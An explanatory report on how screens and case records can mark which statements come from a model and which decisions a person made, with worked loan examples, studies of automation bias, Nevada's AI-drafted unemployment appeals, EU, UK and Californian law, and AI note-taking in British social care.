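# Interface signals that separate a model's inference from a human decision

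## What the signals are and what they are meant to prevent

Lenders, benefits offices and employers use models to help decide who gets a loan, a payment or a job interview. A model here is software that uses data about past cases to infer something nobody has observed, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying. In many of these organisations, a human reviewer, such as a loan officer, caseworker, adjudicator or recruiter, still makes or approves the final decision.

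A boundary signal is anything on the reviewer's screen or in the case record that shows where the model's inference ends and the person's decision begins. It can be as small as the word "estimated" beside a number. Designers add these signals because a reviewer who can see which parts of a file are inferences may catch more of the model's mistakes, and because someone who later has to explain or challenge the outcome needs to know who decided it.

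### One loan file

In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a lender for a four-year loan of $15,000. When the loan officer opens her file, the screen shows only the first two columns of this table.

| Line | Value | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,200 | The applicant typed it into a form, and nobody has checked it |
| Default risk | 9% | A model estimated it from her income, debts and payment history |
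| Recommendation | Decline | Software compared the 9% with the lender's limit of 8% |
| Decision | Decline | The system copied the recommendation into the field, and the officer pressed "confirm" |

The 9% risk appears in the same type as the income above it, with nothing to mark it as an estimate, so the officer can easily read it as a fact about the applicant, like her age. The figure is a prediction based on past borrowers with similar records, about nine in a hundred of whom stopped paying. It can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. If the applicant mistyped her income and really earns $5,200, the model might put the risk at 7% and the recommendation would flip, but nothing on the screen shows the officer that one line depends on another.

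The bottom two lines are easy to confuse in a different way. A rule produced the word "decline", and the system put it in the decision field before the officer arrived. Once she presses "confirm", the record shows the decision under her name. Someone reading the record a year later cannot tell whether she spent twenty minutes on the file or four seconds.

Written text makes the problem worse. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now use AI to draft loan memos as well as to score borrowers, and many have not updated their internal rules to match. If a memo says "the applicant has a stable income", readers can't tell from the wording whether the model is restating a payslip or drawing its own conclusion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language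 models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so readers struggle to spot the errors.

### Three families of signal

**Provenance markers** show where a statement came from: a document, a person, a calculation or a model's inference. In the loan file, "stated by applicant, unverified" beside the income and "model estimate" beside the 9% would be provenance markers. The officer can use them to see what kind of checking each line needs, but not whether the line is true. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) explains that naming a source does not establish that it supports the statement, and that a passage can support a statement the model actually produced from what it had memorised in training. When a model writes its own markers, they can likewise have context faithfulness (the file supports the claim) without process faithfulness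 (the stated step reflects what actually produced the answer).

**Confidence displays** show how likely the model's output is to be correct, as a number, a band, a word or a picture. The 9% default risk is the output itself, though it is easy to mistake for a confidence level, and it does not mean that the model is 91% sure. A confidence display would add, for instance, a plausible range of 5% to 14%. That range straddles the lender's 8% limit, so the officer would know that the estimate only weakly supports "decline". The display's usefulness depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the model is correct. Even a well-calibrated display describes groups of cases. If a model is right in 80% of the files marked "80% sure", the officer still has to find out whether the file in front of her is one of the 20% it gets wrong.

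**Attribution cues** record whether a model, a person or both produced a recommendation or a decision. For example, the label "Recommended by model, confirmed by officer" lets an auditor or an applicant find the person to ask. It doesn't show how hard that person thought before confirming or how good the decision was.

A real screen usually mixes all of these, and a reviewer may treat each line differently. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose describing an interface as separate pieces of AI information, each of which influences the person's reasoning in its own way. Most research instead assumes a single recommendation to accept or ignore. They developed the idea with intensive-care physicians, but it also applies to the loan file. The officer might accept the 9%, notice that nobody has verified the income, and reject the recommendation.

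### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Boundary signals are mainly meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two errors this bias caused with older automated systems, in settings such as aviation: people overlooked problems the system failed to flag, and they acted on wrong advice. A loan officer who follows a mistaken "decline" makes the second error. The first is harder to notice. If the model never received the applicant's second loan and so doesn't flag it, an officer who has come to assume that no warning means no problem won't look for it.

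Automation bias predates AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers have demonstrated it in medicine, personnel selection, public administration and other fields. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported concern among bank leaders that inattentive staff miss errors made by models that are usually right.

Automation bias is a tendency in a person's mind, so researchers judge a signal by counting what people do. They count overreliance, which is following the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Neither is the same as trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without having assessed its advice. A survey in which officers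 say they feel comfortable with the model therefore does not show how often they overrely or underrely on it.

### A hundred cases

Suppose the lender reviews 100 files for which it knows the right recommendation. The model was wrong in 20 of them, and the officers followed it in 14 of those. It was right in the other 80, and the officers rejected its recommendation in 12 of those.

| | Officer followed the model | Officer rejected the model | Total |
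|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Officers follow the model in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, an overreliance rate of 70%, and override it in 12 of the 80 cases where it is right, an underreliance rate of 15%. The overreliance rate is much higher, but the two produce almost the same number of bad decisions because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong. Because there are only two possible outcomes, approve or decline, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the correct decision, so the officers make 68 + 6 = 74 correct decisions. The model alone would have made 80. Human review makes the results worse in this office, and a manager who saw only that officers agree with the model 82% of the time could not tell.

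Now the lender adds the line "AI estimates can be wrong" to every file. The officers become warier of all the model's estimates, right or wrong. They follow the model in 10 of the 20 wrong cases instead of 14, so overreliance drops to 50%. They also reject it in 20 of the 80 right cases instead of 12, so underreliance rises to 25%. Correct decisions fall from 74 to 70. In general, with overreliance *o* and underreliance *u* as fractions, this office gets 80(1 − *u*) + 20(1 − *o*) decisions right. A one-point rise in underreliance loses as many correct decisions as a four-point fall in overreliance gains. This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a lender who loses $15,000 on a defaulted loan may weigh them differently from an applicant who should have got a loan.

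The trade-off arises because a general warning changes how willing people are to follow the model but doesn't help them see when it is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this with 400 online participants, who answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. The results cover cases where the first answer and the advice differed. On the logic questions, highlighting words that the model had generated with low probability cut overreliance from 56% to 38%. Underreliance rose from 34% to 48%, but not significantly. In the bean task, the intervention was to show the model's steps without the final number, which people had to work out themselves. If any move towards the model's figure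 counts as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57% and underreliance rose from 9% to 33%, both statistically significant changes.

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered hard general-knowledge questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation to a bare answer made people reject fewer right answers (21.8%, down from 32.8%) and accept more wrong ones (82.8%, up from 78.2%).

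The two rates can fall together. When the same experiment replaced the explanation with source links, rejection of right answers fell to 26.6% and acceptance of wrong ones fell to 68.2%. The links let people check the answer, and those who opened them did better, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Bo and colleagues also found one signal that improved the balance, the crudest they tried, which was a fixed reminder under every answer to verify the information. On the logic questions, overreliance fell from 56% to 44% and underreliance from 34% to 29%. The reminder did not significantly improve the balance in the bean task, and they doubt that its effect would last in long use, because people respond less to a signal they see repeatedly (habituation).

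None of these participants was deciding a real person's loan, which is typical of the field, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Raees and Papangelis also describe a flaw in the simple count used for the table above. An officer who would have declined the applicant anyway counts as overreliant when the model wrongly recommends declining, even though the model did not change the decision. Most recent experiments, including the one by Bo and colleagues, record the person's own answer first to show whether the model influenced it, but few offices do this. A lender also never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

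### The tools in credit, welfare and hiring

The typical credit tool estimates the chance of default, as in the loan file. In *AI's impact on banking*, a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report on workshops with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits on their data. None let a model keep learning after launch. Loan officers and credit analysts are the usual reviewers, though banks sometimes automate small retail loans entirely, according to the article's annex. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it to the whole sector.

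Benefits offices use two kinds of software. One calculates by applying the legal formula to a claimant's circumstances, for example working out a housing payment from rent and household size. Its errors come from wrong inputs or badly coded rules. The other makes inferences. It scores claims for the chance of fraud or error and passes those with high scores to staff. The Dutch system SyRI was of this second kind. It linked records from several public bodies to select people for fraud checks until a court stopped it in 2020. Caseworkers and investigators see the flags, and adjudicators decide entitlement. A caseworker who reads "high risk" as "has cheated" makes the same mistake as the loan officer with the 9%, and the claimant may lose her rent money as a result.

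Employers mostly use hiring tools early, before an applicant has met anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank CVs, assess candidates through games or psychometric tests, score interview answers, and in some cases predict personality from the way a candidate speaks in a video. One company in the report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Recruiters are nominally the reviewers, but ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of these employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so practice across the whole market could be better or worse.

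### Better decisions and clear responsibility

Boundary signals are meant to reduce wrong decisions and to ensure that a particular person answers for each decision and that the people affected can find out who it was. Either aim can be met without the other, and hiring is the clearest example.

A lender can achieve the second aim without the first. If it stamps every file "recommended by model, decided by" followed by the officer's name and the time, an auditor knows whom to ask. But an officer who keeps confirming whatever the field already holds still follows the model in 14 of its 20 mistakes, and she is now answerable for them. The lender could also pursue the first aim while failing at the second. In the table above, removing the officers would add six correct decisions per hundred, but no person would have considered the applicants' cases.

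An attribution cue can also be wrong about who is responsible for a decision. The ICO found that employers may class a tool as decision support when in practice it makes the decision. It also found that the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement was sharpest where employers rejected candidates. For example, the label "Decided by recruiter" is false if the recruiter opened only the top-ranked files.

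The EU's AI Act has a similar mismatch. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that built it, to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and that its causes include motivation and organisation as well as design. In the loan example, the software company can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how many files the officer has to clear in a morning.

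## Deciding which steps are the model's and which are the person's

Before a designer can label the boundary between inference and decision, someone has to find it. It is safer to follow a case from start to finish and look at what each person could have changed than to rely on job titles and product descriptions, which are poor guides.

### Mapping a workflow

1. List every step whose output a later step uses. Include steps that nobody watches, such as a transcript, a cut-off score or a field that the software fills in advance.
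2. Beside each step, write who or what produces its output: a person in a named role, a fixed rule or a model. "The system" is too vague, because rules and models go wrong in different ways.
3. Wherever a person handles the case, write down what she could change, what information she would have, and how much time and trouble the change would cost her.
4. Mark the settling point, which is the earliest step after which the outcome hardly ever changes.

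The last step needs records as well as interviews. Suppose the officers in the loan example confirm 97 of every 100 recommendations. They may be adding little more than a name to an outcome that was settled when the software compared the 9% risk with the lender's 8% limit. Or they may be studying every file and agreeing because the model is usually right. To find out, the lender has to look at files where the model was wrong, or ask officers for their own view before they see the recommendation.

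Different parts of one decision can also be made at different steps. For example, a person may choose the outcome while a model selects the facts that the written reasons rely on.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When Nevada refuses someone unemployment benefits, they can appeal to a state employee called an appeals referee, who holds a hearing and writes a decision. Writing the decision took three hours on average in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state's employment agency had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals after the pandemic, and it hired Google to supply a tool that drafts the decisions. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a language model retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals,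 and uses them with the hearing record to write a recommended decision.

The map below follows the process the agency described to The Nevada Independent in March 2026 (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). The steps after a disagreement come from the agency's 2024 plan, as Gizmodo reported it.

| Step | Who or what produces the output | What the referee could change |
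|---|---|---|
| Hearing, by video | The referee, who takes evidence from all sides | She can ask another question |
| Transcript | A transcription of the call | Mistakes she notices from memory or notes |
| Search for relevant law and past appeals | The model | The law cited, if she looks it up herself |
| Draft ruling, in about five minutes | The model | Nothing until it is finished |
| Review, 10 to 30 minutes | The referee | Facts, reasoning and outcome |
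| Signature | The referee | She signs, or she revises the draft and the agency investigates the discrepancy |
| Appeal to a court | A judge | Nothing, and the judge cannot replace her judgment on questions of fact |

The order of the steps helps the referee because she hears the witnesses before the model writes anything, whereas the loan officer first learns about the applicant from a screen that already shows "decline". Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, made this point in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, saying that referees took part in the hearing and "know what they're looking for". A referee may well have made up her mind before she opens the draft. If she wrote down a provisional outcome right after the hearing, the agency could later see how often the draft changed it.

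The findings of fact are more exposed to the model's errors than the outcome is. A claimant might testify that she left her job because her employer stopped paying her on time, while the draft records only that she resigned. A referee who already thinks the claim should fail may sign without noticing the omission. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court may be unable to overturn a decision that rests on a fact the model made up, because the court must defer to the referee on questions of fact. The referee's review is therefore the last real check on those findings, and any she does not question are settled as the model drafted them.

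Disagreeing with the draft also takes more work than agreeing. A referee can accept the draft by signing it, but rejecting it means rewriting it and triggering an investigation. The agency has good reason to investigate, since that is how it would find faults in the tool, but a referee with a full caseload has a reason to avoid an investigation.

#### How long the review takes

The agency has given very different figures for how long the review takes. In 2025 Stanfield told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five. In 2026 a spokesperson said the human part took 10 to 30 minutes. With the longer figures, a case takes 15 to 35 minutes in total. That saves more than two hours on an appeal that used to take three, but nothing on the simplest ones, which the agency says a person can finish in ten minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo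 that the promised saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". The later figures suggest that long cases could save time even with a less cursory review, though they still leave the referee little time to read.

If people speak at 150 words a minute and a referee reads at 250, the transcript of a one-hour hearing takes 36 minutes to read. A five-hour hearing, the longest Stanfield mentioned, takes three hours. In 10 to 30 minutes, a referee can compare the draft with her memory and look up a few passages, but she can't reread the record of a long hearing. In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but the draft doesn't show that a document was missed, so she has to remember that it existed.

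The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

#### What the 90% requirement means

The contract requires the tool to reach a decision that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and The Nevada Independent reported that the state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. At exactly 90%, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If they caught half of these, 50 people or employers would get a wrong ruling. Human referees make mistakes too, so the tool might still be an improvement, but the agency can't tell from the 90% figure alone. It would also need the error rate of referees deciding the same appeals without the tool.

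The figure also depends on how the state workers judged the drafts. A worker who reads a fluent draft before deciding whether it is correct is open to the same automation bias as a referee. Old appeals offer a better check because a person decided them without seeing the tool's answer. But a draft can reach the right outcome by citing the wrong law, so matching the old decision does not show that the ruling is sound.

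#### The critics and the agency

Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, makes the fullest case against the tool in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*. He argues that the whole safeguard depends on people who tend to defer to machines, and that the agency has added to the pressure on referees to accept the drafts. Its director has publicly backed the $2.6 million system, and a referee who keeps rejecting drafts slows down a process built for speed. Driscoll also objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that a model wrote the draft. State senator Skip Daly expects deference to grow over time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

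The agency answers that it issues no ruling without human review and that two state workers take part in the process. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), its entry for a 2025 technology award, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation wrote that referees keep full authority and accountability for every final decision. It had also planned a committee that would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for invented content and bias. These replies establish who may change a ruling, but not how often anyone does, which is what the critics are asking.

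It is even unclear from the public record when the tool went into use. The award entry gives the project dates as April 2024 to "present" and credits the tool with cutting turnaround time by up to 75%. Stanfield spoke in May 2025 as if referees were already using it. In March 2026, however, the agency was still testing it on old appeals and planned to launch it within weeks. If the later account is right, the 75% figure cannot come from a full launch on live appeals.

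By September 2026 the agency had begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). No one had reviewed cases where it failed or where automation bias might have affected a ruling. State senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who lost benefits and could not reach a person during the appeal, though he did not tie those cases to the tool. In August, a legislative committee approved a request for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions. The legislature will take it up in the session that begins on 1 February 2027. Senator Dina Neal wants an audit of any agency that reports no problems.

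### Where the law puts the boundary

None of the following laws binds Nevada's agency, but they are useful for judging a map like the one above because lawmakers had to decide when a person's part in a decision is large enough to count.

| Law | What it asks about the human part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? | Has applied since May 2018 |
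| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Is there meaningful human involvement in taking the decision? | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Does a person understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision? | In force since January 2026, with duties for existing uses of automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Can the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias and override the output? | Applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 |

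#### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

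An organisation could try to avoid rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by putting a person at the end of the process. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

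The CJEU dealt with a different gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet her payments and passes this score to lenders. The agency could argue that it only prepared a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation would have let the companies circumvent Article 22.

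This legal test corresponds to the settling point in the mapping procedure. If the 9% in the loan example came from an outside agency, and a score above 8% nearly always led to refusal, the agency's calculation could count as the decision, whoever pressed "confirm". The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a lender whose officers depart from the score in one case out of ten can't be sure whether the score counts as the decision. The reasoning may also apply outside credit, for example to a company that sells employers a ranking of candidates, but the judgment concerned a credit score.

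#### The British and Californian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act also loosens the restrictions on these decisions. Organisations may make most of them if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Deciding whether involvement is "meaningful" takes much judgment, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not qualify.

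California's definition is more exact. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in important decisions about lending, jobs and some other matters. A business falls outside the rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules apply only to businesses, so they don't cover government benefits offices, and they exempt much of the financial data that federal privacy law already covers.

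Nevada's referees would probably meet the first condition, as specialists in unemployment law, and they have the authority that the third requires. It is doubtful that they meet the second, because whether a referee analyses the other relevant information in a long case depends on what she does in her 10 to 30 minutes, which can't be determined from a job description. The loan officer is less likely to meet it. If she sees only the two columns on her screen, she may not have the information she is supposed to analyse.

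In all three places, an organisation that can show real human involvement avoids a set of duties. This gives it a reason to describe a weak review as a strong one, so an auditor should ask for both the written procedure and records of what reviewers did.

#### The AI Act's duty on automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article does not determine who made a decision. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

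These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain both articles. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, and The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses affected. This category also includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. For now, designers in these three sectors can treat Article 14 as a specification to prepare for, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

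Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the automation-bias duty will be easy to enforce even then. The Act requires providers to make awareness possible, and awareness is a state of mind. A provider could point to an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, and a regulator would struggle to show that these were insufficient. Awareness also does not guarantee better decisions, since a tired officer who knows all about automation bias can still follow a wrong "decline".

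Proving that the bias affected a particular case is harder still. The regulator would need to know that the recommendation was wrong, that the officer would have decided differently without it, and that she followed it out of deference. Following a wrong recommendation can be reasonable if the file gave no hint of the error. Bias is easier to detect across many cases, but this requires knowing the right answers, and a lender doesn't have them for the applicants it turned down.

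Laux and Ruschemeier therefore question whether the Act should regulate the risk of biased decisions directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also propose that the technical standards that support the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could then require providers to test their screens with reviewers, and an inspector could check that they had done so. An inspector can also check whether the deployer has trained officers and authorized them to override the model, though this does not show that officers use the training or the authority.

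### Signs that the boundary exists only on paper

An override rate near zero is the best-known warning sign, and it is most useful when an office compares it with the model's error rate. If Nevada's tool gets exactly 90% of outcomes right and referees change the outcome in one draft out of 100, at least nine of every 100 rulings go out wrong under a referee's signature, even if that one change is correct. In general, the share of wrong decisions can't be lower than the model's error rate minus the override rate. But a higher override rate doesn't prove that review is good. In the office with a hundred loan files, the model was wrong 20 times and officers overrode it 18 times, but only six of those overrides corrected a mistake.

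Review times can show that a boundary exists only on paper, even when no one knows the right answers. The office can estimate how long a file takes to read and compare this with the time reviewers spend on it. Driscoll cites an extreme example from outside the three sectors, in litigation over American health insurers' software, where doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial. Less extreme times are harder to interpret, because an experienced officer can judge a simple file quickly and a timer may keep running while she answers the phone. It is more telling if reviewers spend the same few minutes on a two-page file as on a two-hundred-page one.

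Other signs are visible on the screen. The reviewer may see the model's summary but be unable to open the documents behind it, so she has no basis for disagreeing. Or she may be able to agree with one click but have to fill in a form and get a manager's approval to disagree.

When a model decides which cases a person sees, average review times and override rates can hide the decisions that no person reviewed. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and recruiters spend ten minutes on each of the 100 that the model ranks highest. Their records will show careful reviews and perhaps a reasonable number of overrides, but the other 9,900 applicants were rejected because of the model's ranking, without a recruiter opening their files. An office can detect this by measuring review times and overrides separately for the people it turned down.

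## Marking where each statement in a file came from

Once an office knows which steps the model handles, it can mark the model's statements on the screen. A single "AI" tag is too coarse because it would leave both an income the applicant typed in and one on a payslip unmarked, though the loan officer should treat them differently. Five marks cover most of what a case file contains.

| Mark | Use it when | Record with it | How a reviewer checks it |
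|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | A person said or wrote it | Who, when, and whether anyone has verified it | Ask the person, or ask for a document |
| Copied | The same words or figures appear in a document | The document and page | Open the page and compare |
| Calculated | A fixed rule worked it out | The rule and its inputs | Check the inputs, then redo the sum |
| Inferred | A model produced it | The model, the date and the material it used | Read that material and see whether it supports the statement |
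| Judged | The reviewer reached the view herself | Her name, the date and her reasons | Read the reasons, or ask her |

Even an accurate paraphrase by a model belongs under "inferred", because the model chose what to keep and how to word it. A legal opinion quoted by EIN, a British immigration-law site, makes the same distinction about two asylum tools, which it says "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of only indexing or organising the source. Software can apply the rule automatically by marking a statement "copied" if its exact words appear in the document and "inferred" if they don't.

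A statement that depends on others inherits their weaknesses. The "decline" in the loan file is calculated, but from an inferred 9%, so an officer who sees only "calculated" may think it more certain than it is. The mark should therefore name the inputs. A client's words in a transcript are "stated", but speech-recognition software may have transcribed them incorrectly, so the mark should give the time in the recording.

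Pressing "confirm" should never change a statement's mark from "inferred" to "judged", because that would erase the evidence that a model wrote it. An officer who agrees with the statement can add her name alongside the original mark as the person who checked it.

### The loan file and a care record

With these marks, the loan file looks like this.

| Line | Value | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,200 | Stated by applicant, unverified |
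| Default risk | 9% | Inferred by credit model from income, debts and payment history |
| Recommendation | Decline | Calculated: 9% (inferred) is above the 8% limit |
| Decision | Empty | Judged by the officer, once she has decided |

The officer can now see that the recommendation depends on an income nobody has checked. If she asks for a payslip and it shows $5,200, the first mark changes to "copied from payslip". Because income is listed as an input to the 9% figure, the software can flag that figure as out of date until the model runs again.

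Care records contain more prose, which makes the sources harder to separate. In a hypothetical case, a council social worker visits Mrs Ellis to assess whether the council should pay for help at home. An AI tool drafts four sentences from the recording and the file, and the social worker adds a fifth:

"Mrs Ellis has fallen twice since March. Her GP's letter lists arthritis in both knees. She scores 11 on the needs form. She is socially isolated. She needs a carer every morning."

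All five statements sound like the social worker's own findings, but each needs a different mark, and each mark can fail differently when the text is passed on.

| Statement and mark | Someone edits it | A model summarises it | Someone pastes it as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls: stated by Mrs Ellis, 12 minutes into the recording | If "twice" becomes "several times", she never said it and the mark is false | "History of falls" is now inferred | Her account reads as an established fact |
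| Arthritis: copied from the GP's letter | Any change breaks the match, so software can remove the mark | "Poor mobility" is inferred from the letter | The link disappears, but the words "GP's letter" still name the source |
| Score of 11: calculated from the needs form | A score typed in by hand no longer follows from the form | "High needs" replaces the number and is inferred | Nobody can see which answers produced the 11 |
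| Isolation: inferred from her remark that her daughter has moved away | It stays inferred, with the editor's name added | "Lacks support" is an inference from an inference | It looks like the social worker's assessment |
| Morning carer: judged by the social worker | If a colleague changes it, the judgment is no longer hers | "Needs daily care" may go further than she meant | The system may credit whoever pasted it |

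The GP sentence survives pasting best because it states its source in words. Colours, icons and pop-up notes are lost in plain text, so anything important should have its source written into the sentence, as in "Mrs Ellis said she had fallen twice since March."

A summary can also leave a statement out, and marks on the remaining sentences don't show that it's missing. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. A social worker could check every sentence of such a summary against the file, find them all true, and still underestimate how much help the woman needed.

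### The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of social work

Pasting is routine in British social work. Many councils now use tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the official document with a language model. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director, published a study of these tools in February 2026. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation, the research took place between spring and autumn 2025.

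Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, explained the findings at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and experts from industry and universities. Most interviewees said the tools saved time, ranging from an occasional two or three minutes to half the time they had spent on documents. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

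Even enthusiastic users had seen the tools make things up. One draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. (CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's summary of research on AI, describes erroneous warnings of this kind appearing "in official records", but that did not happen in the case Bruff described.) Other drafts contained wrong names, or focused on the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted them to cover parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

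The tools also changed the language of the notes. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Unless the file marks such a phrase as the tool's, anyone who reads it years later, perhaps the child herself, will assume that the social worker chose it.

Some people checked drafts line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Parker says the longest checks took hours. None of the interviewees thought errors had got into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work.

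#### What interviews can establish

One credible account is enough to show that a tool can invent a mention of suicidal ideation. The interviews also show that "reviewed by a social worker" can mean a two-minute skim or a line-by-line check. But they can't show whether records have got worse or provide an error rate, especially when people trust their own checking and doubt their colleagues'. Parker acknowledges that the tools may produce notes at least as good as an overworked social worker's.

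To find out, a council would have to compare a random sample of finished records, including some that social workers wrote by hand, with the recordings. According to Bruff, councils' own evaluations have tended to measure time saved instead.

Some quality checks may even make the model's contribution harder to see. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff there must edit every note before copying it into the case system. Managers then check that records are personal to the family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". This encourages real editing but removes the last clue to which sentences a model wrote. Bruff argued that AI use should be easier for decision-makers to identify, since courts may rely on these records.

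Councils have had different rules, and Bruff's team found that some banned the tools from statutory work. In November 2026 the Department for Education issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, the first guidance in England to cover both children's and adults' services, but it is non-statutory.

### Labels, highlights and links

A marker can cover a whole document, label a single sentence or link a sentence to the passage it came from. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) distinguishes six styles of citation in model-written text, including in-line citations, quotes and graded highlights. Researchers have tested only some of these styles on people, and mostly outside credit, welfare and hiring.

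**A label on the whole document**, such as "drafted with AI", is easy to add and preserve. It shows outsiders that a model took part but doesn't show reviewers which statements to check. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports the closest experiment in welfare, which measured how such information affects attitudes. The researchers surveyed 1,127 carers in England and randomly assigned each to one of three accounts of a council needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third included the AI summary but didn't mention a check.

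Jed Meers, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell steeply on nearly every measure when the account didn't mention a check. When the account did mention one, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the client as a person. The words "checked by a social worker" evidently reassure people, even though the check may have been a two-minute skim.

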